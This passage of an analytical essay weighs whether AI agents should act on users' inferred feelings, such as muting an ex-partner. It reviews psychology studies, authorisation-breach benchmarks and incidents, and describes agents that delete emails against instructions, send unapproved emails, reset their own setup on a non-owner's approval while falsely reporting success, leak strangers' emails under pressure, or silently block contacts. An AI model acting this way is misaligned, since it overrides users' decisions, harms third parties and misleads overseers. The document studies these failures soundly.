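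There is also some evidence about meeting in person. *Contact With an Ex-Partner Is Associated With Psychological Distress After Marital Separation* followed 122 recently separated adults over five months, using a recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives. Those who saw more of their former partner were not reliably more distressed at the time, but they were more distressed two months later. An increase in contact of one standard deviation was enough to cancel the fall in distress otherwise predicted over those two months. This held only for people without children, so the study gives no reason to expect that less contact would help Ruth in the co-parent variant. A related study found that people who spent less time with a former partner slept better, according to PsyPost's *Individuals who spend less time with ex partner after divorce sleep better*. Neither study assigned anyone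 to more or less contact, and people who keep meeting a former partner may differ from those who don't.

Avoiding Colin is also different from not talking about him. The psychologists Grace Larson and David Sbarra worried that repeatedly asking people to describe their breakups was delaying their recovery, but PsyPost (2015) reports that the questions helped. An agent that steered Ruth away from the topic whenever it upset her could prevent conversations that might help her.

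### Support timed by phones and sensors

Just-in-time adaptive interventions are programs that use short phone surveys or sensor data to decide when to offer someone support, such as a breathing exercise. They are the closest thing to a tested version of Ruth's agent, because the program, rather than the user, chooses when to offer support.

*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) reviewed 23 studies with 2,563 participants and found a small average benefit. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between the treated and control groups in standard deviations. Overall g was 0.15, so the average treated person did better than about 56% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. For symptoms of depression and anxiety, g was 0.21. For well-being it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The review also reports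 an effect of 0.65 at follow-up, up to six months later, but that figure compares people with their own earlier state, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without treatment.

*Positive changes in daily life*, a meta-analysis of phone-based positive psychology exercises, found similarly small effects. Well-being improved by 0.10 and negative feelings fell by 0.05, but neither change was statistically significant.

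These averages are weak evidence about whether inferring a feeling helps, because only eight of the 23 interventions that von Lützow and colleagues reviewed adapted to the person's state. The others used fixed times or simple triggers. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested the timing of prompts. Their participants, mostly students without mental disorders, wore a heart sensor for four days. The program learned how much each person's heartbeat intervals normally varied at a given level of movement. It sent prompts when the variation was clearly lower than expected for 13 minutes out of 28, and also at random times. After each prompt, the 60 people in the first trial breathed slowly for a minute, and the 50 in the second paid attention either to their breath or to an object.

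Self-rated stress fell slightly in both trials, from 2.23 to 2.11 on a five-point scale in the first. It fell about as much after random prompts as after those the sensor triggered. The sensor's timing did improve heart-rate variability, so the sensor was detecting a real physical change. Neither trial included prompts without an exercise, so part of the fall in stress may have come from people rating themselves twice.

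Timing may matter more when people report their own state. In *Positive effects of brief body exercises on mood*, the improvement from a short exercise depended on how negative the person's mood had been beforehand. What people write about themselves also helps a machine predict who wants support. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model tools for searching the phone-sensor data of 50 cancer survivors and had it predict whether each person wanted to change how they felt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people who did and people who didn't, was 0.65 from sensors and past records and 0.74 when it could also read a current diary entry, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test used previously collected data, and the researchers point out that a good prediction does not establish that acting on it helps.

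Support can help even when a system fails to detect the user's feelings. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 smokers a chest strap and wrist sensors meant to detect negative feelings and smoking. The system did not detect strong negative feelings as planned, so the researchers analysed the calmer moments, when the program had either sent a short exercise or not, at random. Among participants who used the system as intended, negative feelings were lower after an exercise in the second week. This result supports the use of short exercises, but it is not evidence for acting on an inferred feeling.

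All the participants in the trials by Schwerdtfeger and Vinci gave informed consent. Schwerdtfeger's team explained the idea of a just-in-time intervention and the exercises in advance, and Vinci's participants could accept, delay or ignore each exercise. None of the programs changed anything in a participant's accounts, so by the standard used for Ruth's agent, they made suggestions and did not act unilaterally. Another program did the opposite of blocking by encouraging participants to seek support from people they knew. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, used survey answers from 25 people awaiting psychotherapy to decide when to give them this encouragement.

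Researchers have also run many randomised trials of chatbots that only talk, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* pools their effects on distress and well-being. Those trials can't show what happens when software decides who may contact the user. Few programs that only offer exercises use the latest sensors to decide when to offer them, as Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*. There seems to be no trial of a system that mutes or blocks people in response to a user's inferred feelings.

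### How avoidance keeps anxiety going

Suppose Ruth believes that one more message from Colin will ruin her week. If she reads one and is upset for only an hour, she learns that her prediction was wrong, and the next message will probably frighten her less. She can't learn this if no message reaches her.

Exposure therapy is a long-established treatment for anxiety disorders. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes how the therapist and client first list feared situations in order of difficulty. The client then faces them repeatedly under safe conditions, without escaping, and learns that what she feared does not happen. Her fear and her urge to avoid the situations decrease. Researchers call the gap between what she expected and what happened "expectancy violation". Recent theories treat it as a main reason the therapy works, according to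 *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, a study of panic disorder.

Avoidance can also outlast the fear that started it. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that people tended to keep avoiding a signal after learning it was harmless, if avoiding it took little effort. An agent makes avoidance almost effortless. Ruth doesn't have to change her number, leave a group chat or even decide anything. Her body may also stay on guard, since Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024), in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training*, found that people's defensive reactions continued through long practice at avoiding a threat.

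*A dimensional measure of safety behavior* reports an experiment that does not fit the theory. People could avoid an unpleasant event partly, instead of all or nothing. The researchers expected this avoidance to preserve fear, but the groups did not differ as predicted. One explanation they offer is that people who could partly avoid the event were never surprised enough by its absence to learn much from it.

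This research applies to Ruth only by analogy, and the analogy fits some of her situations better than others. Reading Colin's messages could teach her that she can cope if they are mostly awkward, but messages full of insults would teach her that he is insulting. In the threat variant, her fear may be accurate, in which case she has nothing to unlearn. The analogy fits the co-parent variant best, because Ruth will have to deal with Colin for years and would benefit from finding it bearable.

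Marshall's finding that people who look up a former partner feel worse is compatible with exposure research, because exposure works by disproving a fear. If someone is afraid that her former partner is happier without her, finding photographs of him looking happy confirms her fear.

### Being told how one feels

When an agent explains why it acted, the obvious reason to give is "You seemed overwhelmed," and hearing that could affect how the user feels.

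The idea goes back to a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Stuart Valins, described in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*. Men looked at pictures of partly undressed women while listening to prerecorded sounds that they believed were their own heartbeats. They reported the most desire when the false heartbeat sped up. Two later teams repeated the experiment and also got the highest ratings with a faster heartbeat, but a slower one produced more desire than a steady heartbeat in one replication and less in the other.

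Newer experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the conditions. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, people rated emotional faces while feeling pulses on the wrist that imitated a faster or slower heartbeat. The pulses made no difference to the ratings on average, but an effect developed with more exposure and was largest for negative emotions. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* found that false heartbeats changed how much pain people reported and their actual heart rate while they waited for the pain. Heart rate did not reliably change with cues that did not seem to come from the body, so people may give special weight to information that seems to come from inside them.

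Users may not notice when feedback about their emotional state is false. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, 12 people heard tones presented as their own heartbeats, and afterwards none reported being suspicious of the cover story.

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested something closer to what an agent would do, because they gave people an interpretation as well as a signal. They showed 64 participants a reading of their skin's electrical activity, which responds to arousal. The system presented the reading to some as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to others as a sign of being "stressed". It gave the rest no interpretation. The label significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Some participants set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had access to something they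 didn't.

Daily life may weaken this effect, because people know more about their own day than about a laboratory task. In a small field study in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users trusted themselves when they were sure how they felt, but data that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. Some felt better after seeing more positive data, while a few felt that the watch had dismissed their bad mood.

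If Ruth was only venting, she might come to believe she is in a worse state than she thought when the agent tells her, "You seemed overwhelmed." The message could also hide the agent's mistake, because if she then agrees, her agreement is not independent evidence that the agent was right.

An agent can explain its action by citing what the user wrote instead of diagnosing a feeling. If it mutes Colin's messages to Ruth, for example, it could tell her, "You wrote that you couldn't take another message, so Colin is muted until eight. Undo?" This gives Ruth the reason and lets her reverse the change. No study seems to have compared such notices with ones that name a feeling, but this one would be easier for Ruth to check because she knows what she typed.

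### Hiding feelings and handing over decisions

If Ruth learns that the agent can silence one of her contacts because she wrote an exasperated sentence, she may stop writing them. She might also become more guarded with her sister, since the agent reads those messages too. That would be a loss if describing a breakup helps people recover from it.

There is little evidence that this happens. The user who softened her wording for Quan and colleagues' app was trying to get better answers from it, and nobody tested whether she confided less in her friends. Hollis and colleagues' survey of 188 people found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, but interest in seeing one's own stress score is a poor guide to how people would behave around an agent that acts on it.

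A second worry is that Ruth will lose confidence in small decisions, such as whether to answer Colin tonight, if the agent makes them for her. She may also get worse at making them without practice. No study in this area seems to have measured such a loss, so the claim rests mostly on analogy with other skills. Von Lützow and colleagues recommend that programs gradually offer less support, so that users learn to manage their own feelings and don't become dependent on the system.

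There is slightly better evidence that support can build confidence when the user does the work. Smokers in Vinci's trial became more confident that they could abstain, and those whose confidence rose more were more likely to succeed. They practised the exercises themselves and could ignore any prompt. But they also received counselling and nicotine replacement, and the trial had no comparison group for this result, so the exercises may not be the cause. Research on breakups offers a looser parallel, since it concerns former partners rather than software. According to the University of Ottawa, people reported more positive feelings when a former partner had supported their autonomy during the breakup.

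### Two versions of Ruth's evening

In the first version, the agent mutes Colin at 11:41 p.m. and shows Ruth the notice that quotes her words. She leaves the mute on and goes to bed. At eight, six messages from him are waiting. She reads them over breakfast and answers the last one, a grudging apology. The mute gave her a quiet night but delayed the messages by only a few hours, so she still learns that she can cope with reading them. If she had only been venting, she could have tapped "Undo" and argued with him until one.

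The benefit is plausible but probably modest. Marshall's diary data suggest by analogy that keeping a former partner out of sight prevents a worse evening, and the just-in-time trials suggest that well-meant support usually helps a little. Neither is evidence that one quiet night would speed Ruth's recovery.

In the second version, the agent blocks Colin without telling Ruth. She has a calm week, which the agent treats as a sign that it was right. Then a friend writes that Colin has been asking about her. The message upsets Ruth, so the agent starts hiding that friend's messages too, and also hides an invitation to a party that Colin will attend. Her friends get no answer and stop inviting her. Ruth grows lonely and sleeps badly, which the agent reads as further distress and a reason to filter more. When she later meets Colin in a supermarket, she is as frightened of him as she was on the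 night the agent blocked him.

This chain of events is hypothetical, and nobody has observed an agent causing it. The hidden block differs from the avoidance that psychologists study because Ruth isn't choosing to avoid anyone. If she knew about the block, she might credit it for her calm and be afraid to lift it. She doesn't know, so she concludes that Colin has lost interest. Either way, she doesn't learn that she can cope with hearing from him.

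The mute ends by itself after one night, while the block continues until someone lifts it. But an action doesn't have to be short to be harmless, since Marshall recommends muting or unfollowing during the first few months. No study identifies when a rest becomes avoidance. For a long mute, the agent could therefore set a date to ask Ruth whether she still wants it, so that it doesn't continue merely because ending it takes effort.

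The bigger difference between the two evenings is whether Ruth knows about the mute. If she does, she can correct it and read Colin's messages whenever she feels ready, as a client in exposure therapy moves on to a harder situation. She can also tell whether her friends have stopped writing or the agent has hidden their messages. If she does not know, the agent can extend a mistake about one contact to others before she notices anything except that she is lonely.

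It is harder to judge how much it matters who chose the action. The evidence of benefit comes from help that people accepted or steps they could take on their own, since participants in the just-in-time trials agreed to take part and Marshall's advice is for people who will do the muting themselves. No experiment seems to have compared a mute the user chose with an identical one an agent imposed. Ruth might sleep equally well after either. A difference would be more likely to appear weeks later, in whether she feels able to decide for herself when to hear from Colin.

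## How often agents go beyond what users authorised

Premise 4 is that Ruth has given permission, or that none is needed. Suppose she has asked her agent to sort her messages and draft replies. The limits of that permission protect her only if the agent keeps to them. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents do this, mostly on tasks that have nothing to do with feelings. The results are still relevant to Ruth, because if an agent oversteps while sorting an inbox, there is less reason to trust it with more discretion when she is upset late at night.

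### What counts as a breach

An agent's authorisation is the range of actions the user has permitted. This is narrower than its access, the range of actions it is technically able to take. For example, Ruth has permitted her agent only to sort her messages, but the access it needs to do this may also let it delete them.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea measurable. Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. The agent breaches its authorisation if it performs any action on the list, whether or not it also completes the task. If Ruth asked "What did Colin want tonight?", the agent would complete the task by telling her. The list would include muting, blocking or answering him.

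This definition does not depend on whether the agent causes harm. In the researchers' opening example, Emily asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It makes the suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing she wanted. But the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself, and she now has to wonder what else it does when she asks for advice. Zhang and colleagues take this view from the law of agency, which requires above all that people acting for someone else stay within the authority they were given.

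As under Tang and colleagues' rule on permission, muting Colin can be a breach even if Ruth would have been glad of it. Ruth can't tell in advance which of the agent's unrequested actions will turn out well, so she can't rely on a limit that applies only when the agent guesses wrong. Someone who cares only about results will still find the stricter limit fussy.

### Breaches in one run out of five

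Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what users authorised, drawn from news reports, online forums, research papers, and legal and policy documents. They turned these into working tasks, then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks. The benchmark, AuthorizationBench, runs on simulated mail, files and other services. The software doesn't stop the agent from overstepping, but the agent can always finish the task without doing so. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

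The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). They ran these 24 combinations 6,864 times in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether a breach had occurred, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

| Runs | Share with a breach |
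|---|---|
| All | 19.2% |
| Best combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Worst combination (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Matched tasks where the breach causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Matched tasks where it does not | 20.8% |
| Matched tasks with a malicious instruction planted in the material | 17.6% |
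| Matched tasks with an ordinary, benign pressure | 23.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' data don't support, for everyday use, their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect a breach in one of them. The tasks derive from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and every task contains a pressure to overstep, so the rate on ordinary errands could be much lower. The figure may be too low in other respects, because the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list and would have missed any others. Runs also lasted only about five minutes, too short to show the slow drift that might occur in an agent that works for someone for months.

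Repetition also raises the risk. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, and in 24.3% of cases the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. Ruth's agent would sort her messages every night, so the chance of a breach over a month matters more to her than the chance in any single run.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable than the overall rate. In one such comparison, more reasoning effort did not reduce breaches overall. GPT-5.6 Sol's breach rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A model that reasons longer can presumably generate more arguments both for and against an unrequested action.

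Whether overstepping would cause direct harm made no statistically reliable difference overall to how often agents did it. Tasks in which overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy accounted for 36.6% of all breaches. A company that tested its agent only for harmful outcomes would miss these breaches. It would probably also miss many of the things Ruth's agent might do, such as silencing Colin for a night.

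Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. One likely reason is that developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, while a vague request or a tempting shortcut doesn't look like an attack. Ruth's evening involves many ordinary pressures and perhaps no attack.

The harness mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol breached its authorisation in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. This fits with *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 695 recorded incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how a company has deployed it, not only on the model. Some of the incidents in which agents did more on their own harmed people who had never used the agent, as would happen to Colin if Ruth's agent blocked him by mistake.

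### The fourteen pressures

AuthorizationBench sorts the pressures on an agent into fourteen types. None of them is the user's emotional state, and only 25 of the 286 tasks are set in personal life. But several of the types could arise on an evening like Ruth's, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Pressure | How it might reach Ruth's agent |
|---|---|
| The instruction leaves its extent unclear | She types, "Deal with Colin's messages" |
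| A phrase has two plausible readings | "I can't take another message from him" may be an order or a complaint |
| An expired instruction still seems to apply | Last month she had his messages held during a work deadline, which has passed |
| Social circumstances change while the instruction stays the same | Colin's father dies, and a silence that was reasonable last week becomes cruel |
| Someone without authority presents an action as reasonable, urgent or caring | A friend writes, "She's in pieces. Just block him for her" |

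The friend's message is the item in the list closest to acting on a user's feelings. But the agent would be relying on another person's account of how Ruth feels, whereas in Ruth's example the reason to act is the agent's own inference. The 23.5% figure combines several ordinary pressures, so it does not show how often an argument based on care leads an agent to go beyond what the user authorised.

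### Whether asking keeps an agent within bounds

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They breached their authorisation in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. Every model had a lower breach rate in runs with a consultation, at both levels of effort. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and setting, the odds of a breach were 40% lower in runs with a consultation.

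Zhang and colleagues caution against concluding from this result that asking prevents breaches. They did not randomly assign some runs to include a question. The agents chose when to ask, and whatever led an agent to ask may also have kept it within what the user had authorised. For example, an instruction with an obvious gap might prompt a question and also make an agent hold back. The adjustment accounted for differences between settings such as travel and finance, but not between individual tasks within them.

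In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked at least one question, but in 214 of these it asked only after the first breach. Counting those 214 as runs without questions would make asking look even more protective. It would also make the comparison unfair, because an agent that oversteps on its second step has had almost no chance to ask first, while one that never oversteps has the whole run to ask.

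The test also used an ideal simulated user, which always replied, refused every action on the task's list, and never tired of questions. Ruth might miss a question, or might tap "yes" to dismiss it. A better test would randomly require some agents to ask before changing anything, and would have real people answer.

### What people approve when an agent asks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) put real people in the position of that simulated user. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and posting publicly that she was travelling.

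Participants used one of three systems. One group approved or refused every action. A second reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. A third wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| System | Average number of questions | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when the agent asked |
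|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides which actions to flag | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the people who decided on everything was statistically significant, but their difference from the model-review group was not. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 extra actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

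The approval rate was high partly because people who had already ruled out a type of action were not asked about it. For instance, people who had chosen "never" for private information never saw a request to read their messages, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. That can't explain why the group blocked fewer extra actions in total, because the total includes automatic refusals. People may have relaxed once they had set rules, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some extra participants directly into the rules group, so the groups were not fully random, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

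This report does not count an action as a breach if the participant approved it, and some people may really have wanted the lounge pass. The experiment measured how readily people authorise things they had not asked for. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user always said no. Asking real users may therefore prevent fewer unrequested actions than the benchmark suggests, though it may also mean that more of those actions are authorised. If Ruth had written "ask me before you mute anyone", the agent would ask her at 11:40 p.m., when her answer is least likely to reflect what she will want in the morning. A standing permission can settle the matter earlier only if she is willing to commit to "allow" or "never".

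Even a firm rule works only if it is applied to the right tools. Yan built a program that uses a language model to work out what each tool does and which of the user's rules apply to it. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. When it sent doubtful cases to the user, the share of tools that should have been blocked but got through without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. A rule such as "never contact anyone about my mood" would be harder to apply than "never delete", because the program would have to judge the content of a message as well as the kind of tool.

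### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. The agent had taken a consequential step without asking in 4.2% of these reports, and had strayed into work outside its task in a further 7.5%. In 1.2%, the agent had asked the user when it should have carried on.

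These figures are shares of complaints, not rates of failure, and most of the posts come from forums about coding or running models at home. People may also be less likely to post about a needless question than about a deleted file. To check how well the posts reflected users' experience, the researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 frequent users of agents. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these people had experienced it. The counts therefore do not show that asking too little is more common than asking too much.

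The same users also rated how severe each failure was, which is more informative. They gave needless questions an average of only 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, one of the lowest scores for any failure. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. This is some evidence that c, the harm done by asking a question, is usually small compared with L. But the participants were thinking of tasks like coding and writing, where a needless question is unlikely to upset someone by showing them a former partner's name.

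Across the 23 kinds of failure, people generally rated the ones they expected to be harder to notice as more serious. This could partly be because hidden things tend to seem more sinister. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only imagined it. However, some of those who only imagined it may have experienced it without noticing.

### Three incidents

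Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, connected her email to an AI assistant called Instinct. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, she reported that it sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her. She said this had broken her trust, and she disconnected the assistant. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026), the journalist Sanuj Bhatia describes working on a reply to a company's press representative when Instinct sent it before he had approved the final text. Nothing bad came of it, and he kept using Instinct but told it always to ask.

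Neither email did direct harm, so both cases resemble Emily's. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in its register of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, classes the Instinct reports as a "hazard", meaning plausible future harm, because nobody had documented actual harm. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, however, the breach was complete when the email was sent. The OECD entry also states that Instinct kept reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. *Incident 1675* in the AI Incident Database gives a more careful account, in which the assistant summarised copies it had kept from before the user disconnected it. Withdrawing access from an agent that infers feelings may likewise not remove what it has already stored about someone.

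Agents sometimes act without asking even when they have been told to ask first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had told it to get permission before acting, but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to Fortune (2026). In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that real inboxes were different.

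One of the fourteen pressures in AuthorizationBench is so much material that the agent loses track of an early instruction, which would fit her account. Yan draws the broader lesson that an instruction in ordinary language may have nothing enforcing it. Coding agents such as Claude Code can also apply "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules through the application itself, outside the model. The same method could stop a personal agent from deleting or blocking anything.

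In the third incident, the agent did ask for approval, but not from its owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. His colleague Natalie emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and Chris had to reinstall everything by hand. It also failed to delete the email from the provider's server.

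Natalie approved the reset but could not authorise it, because she owned neither the agent nor the email account. Ruth's agent could make the same mistake if it asked her sister whether to block Colin. Ash also reported success when it had failed, so an owner who read only its report would have believed that the secret was gone.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not estimate how common they are. They gave the agents unusually free access and ignored some of OpenClaw's security advice. They also found that the agents rarely used the features that let them start work on their own, and usually waited for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. None of the three incidents involved an inference about how the user felt.

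### When an upsetting message changes the agent's behaviour

The argument for acting assumes that Colin's messages upset Ruth, the agent infers this, and it mutes him for that reason. The agent might instead be reacting only to Colin's tone. A language model's next action depends on all the text it is given, including Colin's messages and anything Ruth has written. Hostile messages might make muting more likely because people in stories and advice columns often respond to hostility by cutting someone off. In that case, the agent might mute Colin even if Ruth found him merely tedious.

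The two chains look alike from the outside. The agent could explain either one by saying "you seemed overwhelmed", so its explanation would not show which one occurred. Evidence that models can estimate feelings would not show this either, because an agent that can estimate them well may still act without relying on an estimate.

Shopping experiments show that agents respond to how a page presents products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), researchers varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic online shop, and the agents' choices shifted predictably and substantially. The nudges worked even though the agents had no tiredness or impatience to exploit. The experiment varied sales cues, not emotional language, so it supports the shorter chain only by analogy. Emotional text might have little effect on average but still matter in particular situations,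 such as when a hostile thread makes up most of what the agent is reading.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a case that is closer to this topic, but the evidence is weaker. A researcher, Aditya, wanted an agent called Ash to hand over other people's emails. He accused Ash of violating his privacy, said that time was running out, and then asked for a list. Ash apologised and returned a file with details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Ash seems to have responded to the blame and urgency without inferring anything about its owner. But Shapira and colleagues had no calm version of the request to compare this with, and their agents complied with most requests from strangers.

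If emotional text can directly influence an agent's actions, whoever writes the text gains some control over the agent. Someone who wanted to separate Ruth from her sister might not need access to Ruth's phone. A few frightening messages that appeared to come from the sister could be enough to make the agent hide the sister from Ruth. Ruth's feelings would then be only the excuse for an action that someone else had triggered.

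### Tests that come close

No benchmark seems to test directly whether an agent takes unrequested actions in a user's accounts because of an inferred feeling, but several recent ones test parts of this. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) includes 64 tasks in which a phone agent receives no instruction, only the time, the place, the state of the phone and a record of the user's habits. The agent must act, propose an action and wait for an answer, or stay silent. The right choice in the same situation can differ between users with different routines. Ruth's agent has the same three options, but the benchmark's agent chooses based on the user's habits, which leave a record, rather than the user's feelings.

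*ProAct* (2026) deals more directly with emotion. Its benchmark has 40 scripted scenes for an agent that talks with people through an animated or physical body. The agent should step in during 30 of them, sometimes to offer comfort, and hold back in the other ten. In one of those ten, the user describes a sad scene from a film, and the agent fails if it responds as if the sadness were her own. This is worth testing because models also confused past and present feelings in an earlier study of conversations with a robot. But the agent intervenes only through what it says or does in the conversation, so offering comfort by mistake doesn't cut anyone off.

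*ENPMR-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer an emotional need and find a fitting memory, such as a friendship to mention to someone who feels alone. The agent changes only what it says. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether agents can find unfinished work in a person's emails, chats and documents and complete it. These agents make real changes to files and accounts, but an unfinished task, rather than an emotional need, prompts them to act.

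Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent an inbox like Ruth's, but they would need to vary how hostile Colin's messages are independently of how she says she feels about them. An agent that muted Colin whenever he was hostile, even after Ruth had told a friend that she found the whole thing funny, would be reacting to his messages rather than her feelings. If it muted him only when she was in distress, it would at least be responding to how she felt, and the researchers could then check whether it had asked her first.

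## Which kinds of consent could cover such actions

The first half of premise 4 is that Ruth has permitted her agent to act on what it infers about her feelings. Whether she has depends on what counts as permission, because people use "consent" to mean several different things.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) starts from the claims that consent is extremely important and that it is often suspicious. To illustrate its importance, he quotes Hurd's line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party", though the same people sit at the same table either way. Likewise, Ruth's phone is equally quiet whether she asked the agent to mute it or the agent did so without asking, but muting it without asking takes a decision away from her.

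### Five things people call consent

| Kind | How it arises | How it might arise for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | Someone asks about a particular action and she says yes | The agent asks, "Quiet until eight?" and she taps "yes" |
| Standing permission | She approves a described kind of action in advance, under described conditions | Last Sunday she wrote a rule for evenings like this |
| Implied | She does something that she knows others will take as agreement | The agent has told her that "no more tonight" mutes the sender, and she types it |
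| Presumed | Others treat her as agreeing unless she objects | The company switches on night-time muting for everyone and lets users opt out |
| Hypothetical | She has not agreed, but would have if someone had asked | The agent calculates that she would say yes |

Consent on the spot is the clearest of these and is usually enough for a one-night mute. It is weaker for a permanent block, because Ruth may not want tomorrow what she agrees to at 11:40 p.m. Her consent is also suspect if she lives with a controlling partner who dislikes her sister, since she might sincerely agree to the block because she has given up hoping for anything else. Philosophers call a wish scaled down to fit someone's options an adaptive preference, and Enoch discusses it as one reason to be suspicious of consent. An agent that receives only her tap on "yes" cannot detect this.

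The original argument for acting relies on implied consent. Someone who rolls up a sleeve and holds out an arm to a nurse has agreed to the injection without saying so. Ruth has done two things that might imply consent in the same way. She connected the agent to her messages and told it to sort them, and tonight she typed that she can't take another message from Colin.

Giving someone a job implies permission for the steps it normally involves, but sorting messages doesn't normally include deciding who may send them. A human assistant whom Ruth had asked to sort her post would not conclude that he could return her former partner's letters unopened, however upset she looked. Her sentence about Colin is better evidence of consent, but Ruth doesn't know that the agent will act on a complaint, whereas the patient in the clinic knows how the nurse will interpret an outstretched arm. If the agent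 had explained this last week and she had then typed the same words, it could reasonably have treated them as agreement.

Some countries presume that everyone consents to organ donation unless they opt out. People who defend such a policy usually argue that most of those affected would agree, that they know about the policy and that they can easily refuse. In the invented example of the 10,000 evenings, fewer than one in five of the users the detector flagged would want even a mute, so the company could not presume agreement from an alarm. Among people who type something like Ruth's sentence, 72% would want one, but muting contacts for all of them by default would still impose an unwanted mute on the other 28%, some of whom would never have seen the setting.

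Ruth's gratitude the next morning is approval after the fact. In the law of agency, people can ratify what someone did in their name, which makes it binding on them. If Ruth thanks the agent, she has accepted the mute, and her thanks are good evidence for the next rule she writes, but the agent did not have that evidence when it acted at 11:41 p.m. Her approval is also less informative if the agent has hidden what she would need to judge the action, as when she is grateful for a calm week without knowing about the block that preceded it.

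### "She would agree if asked"

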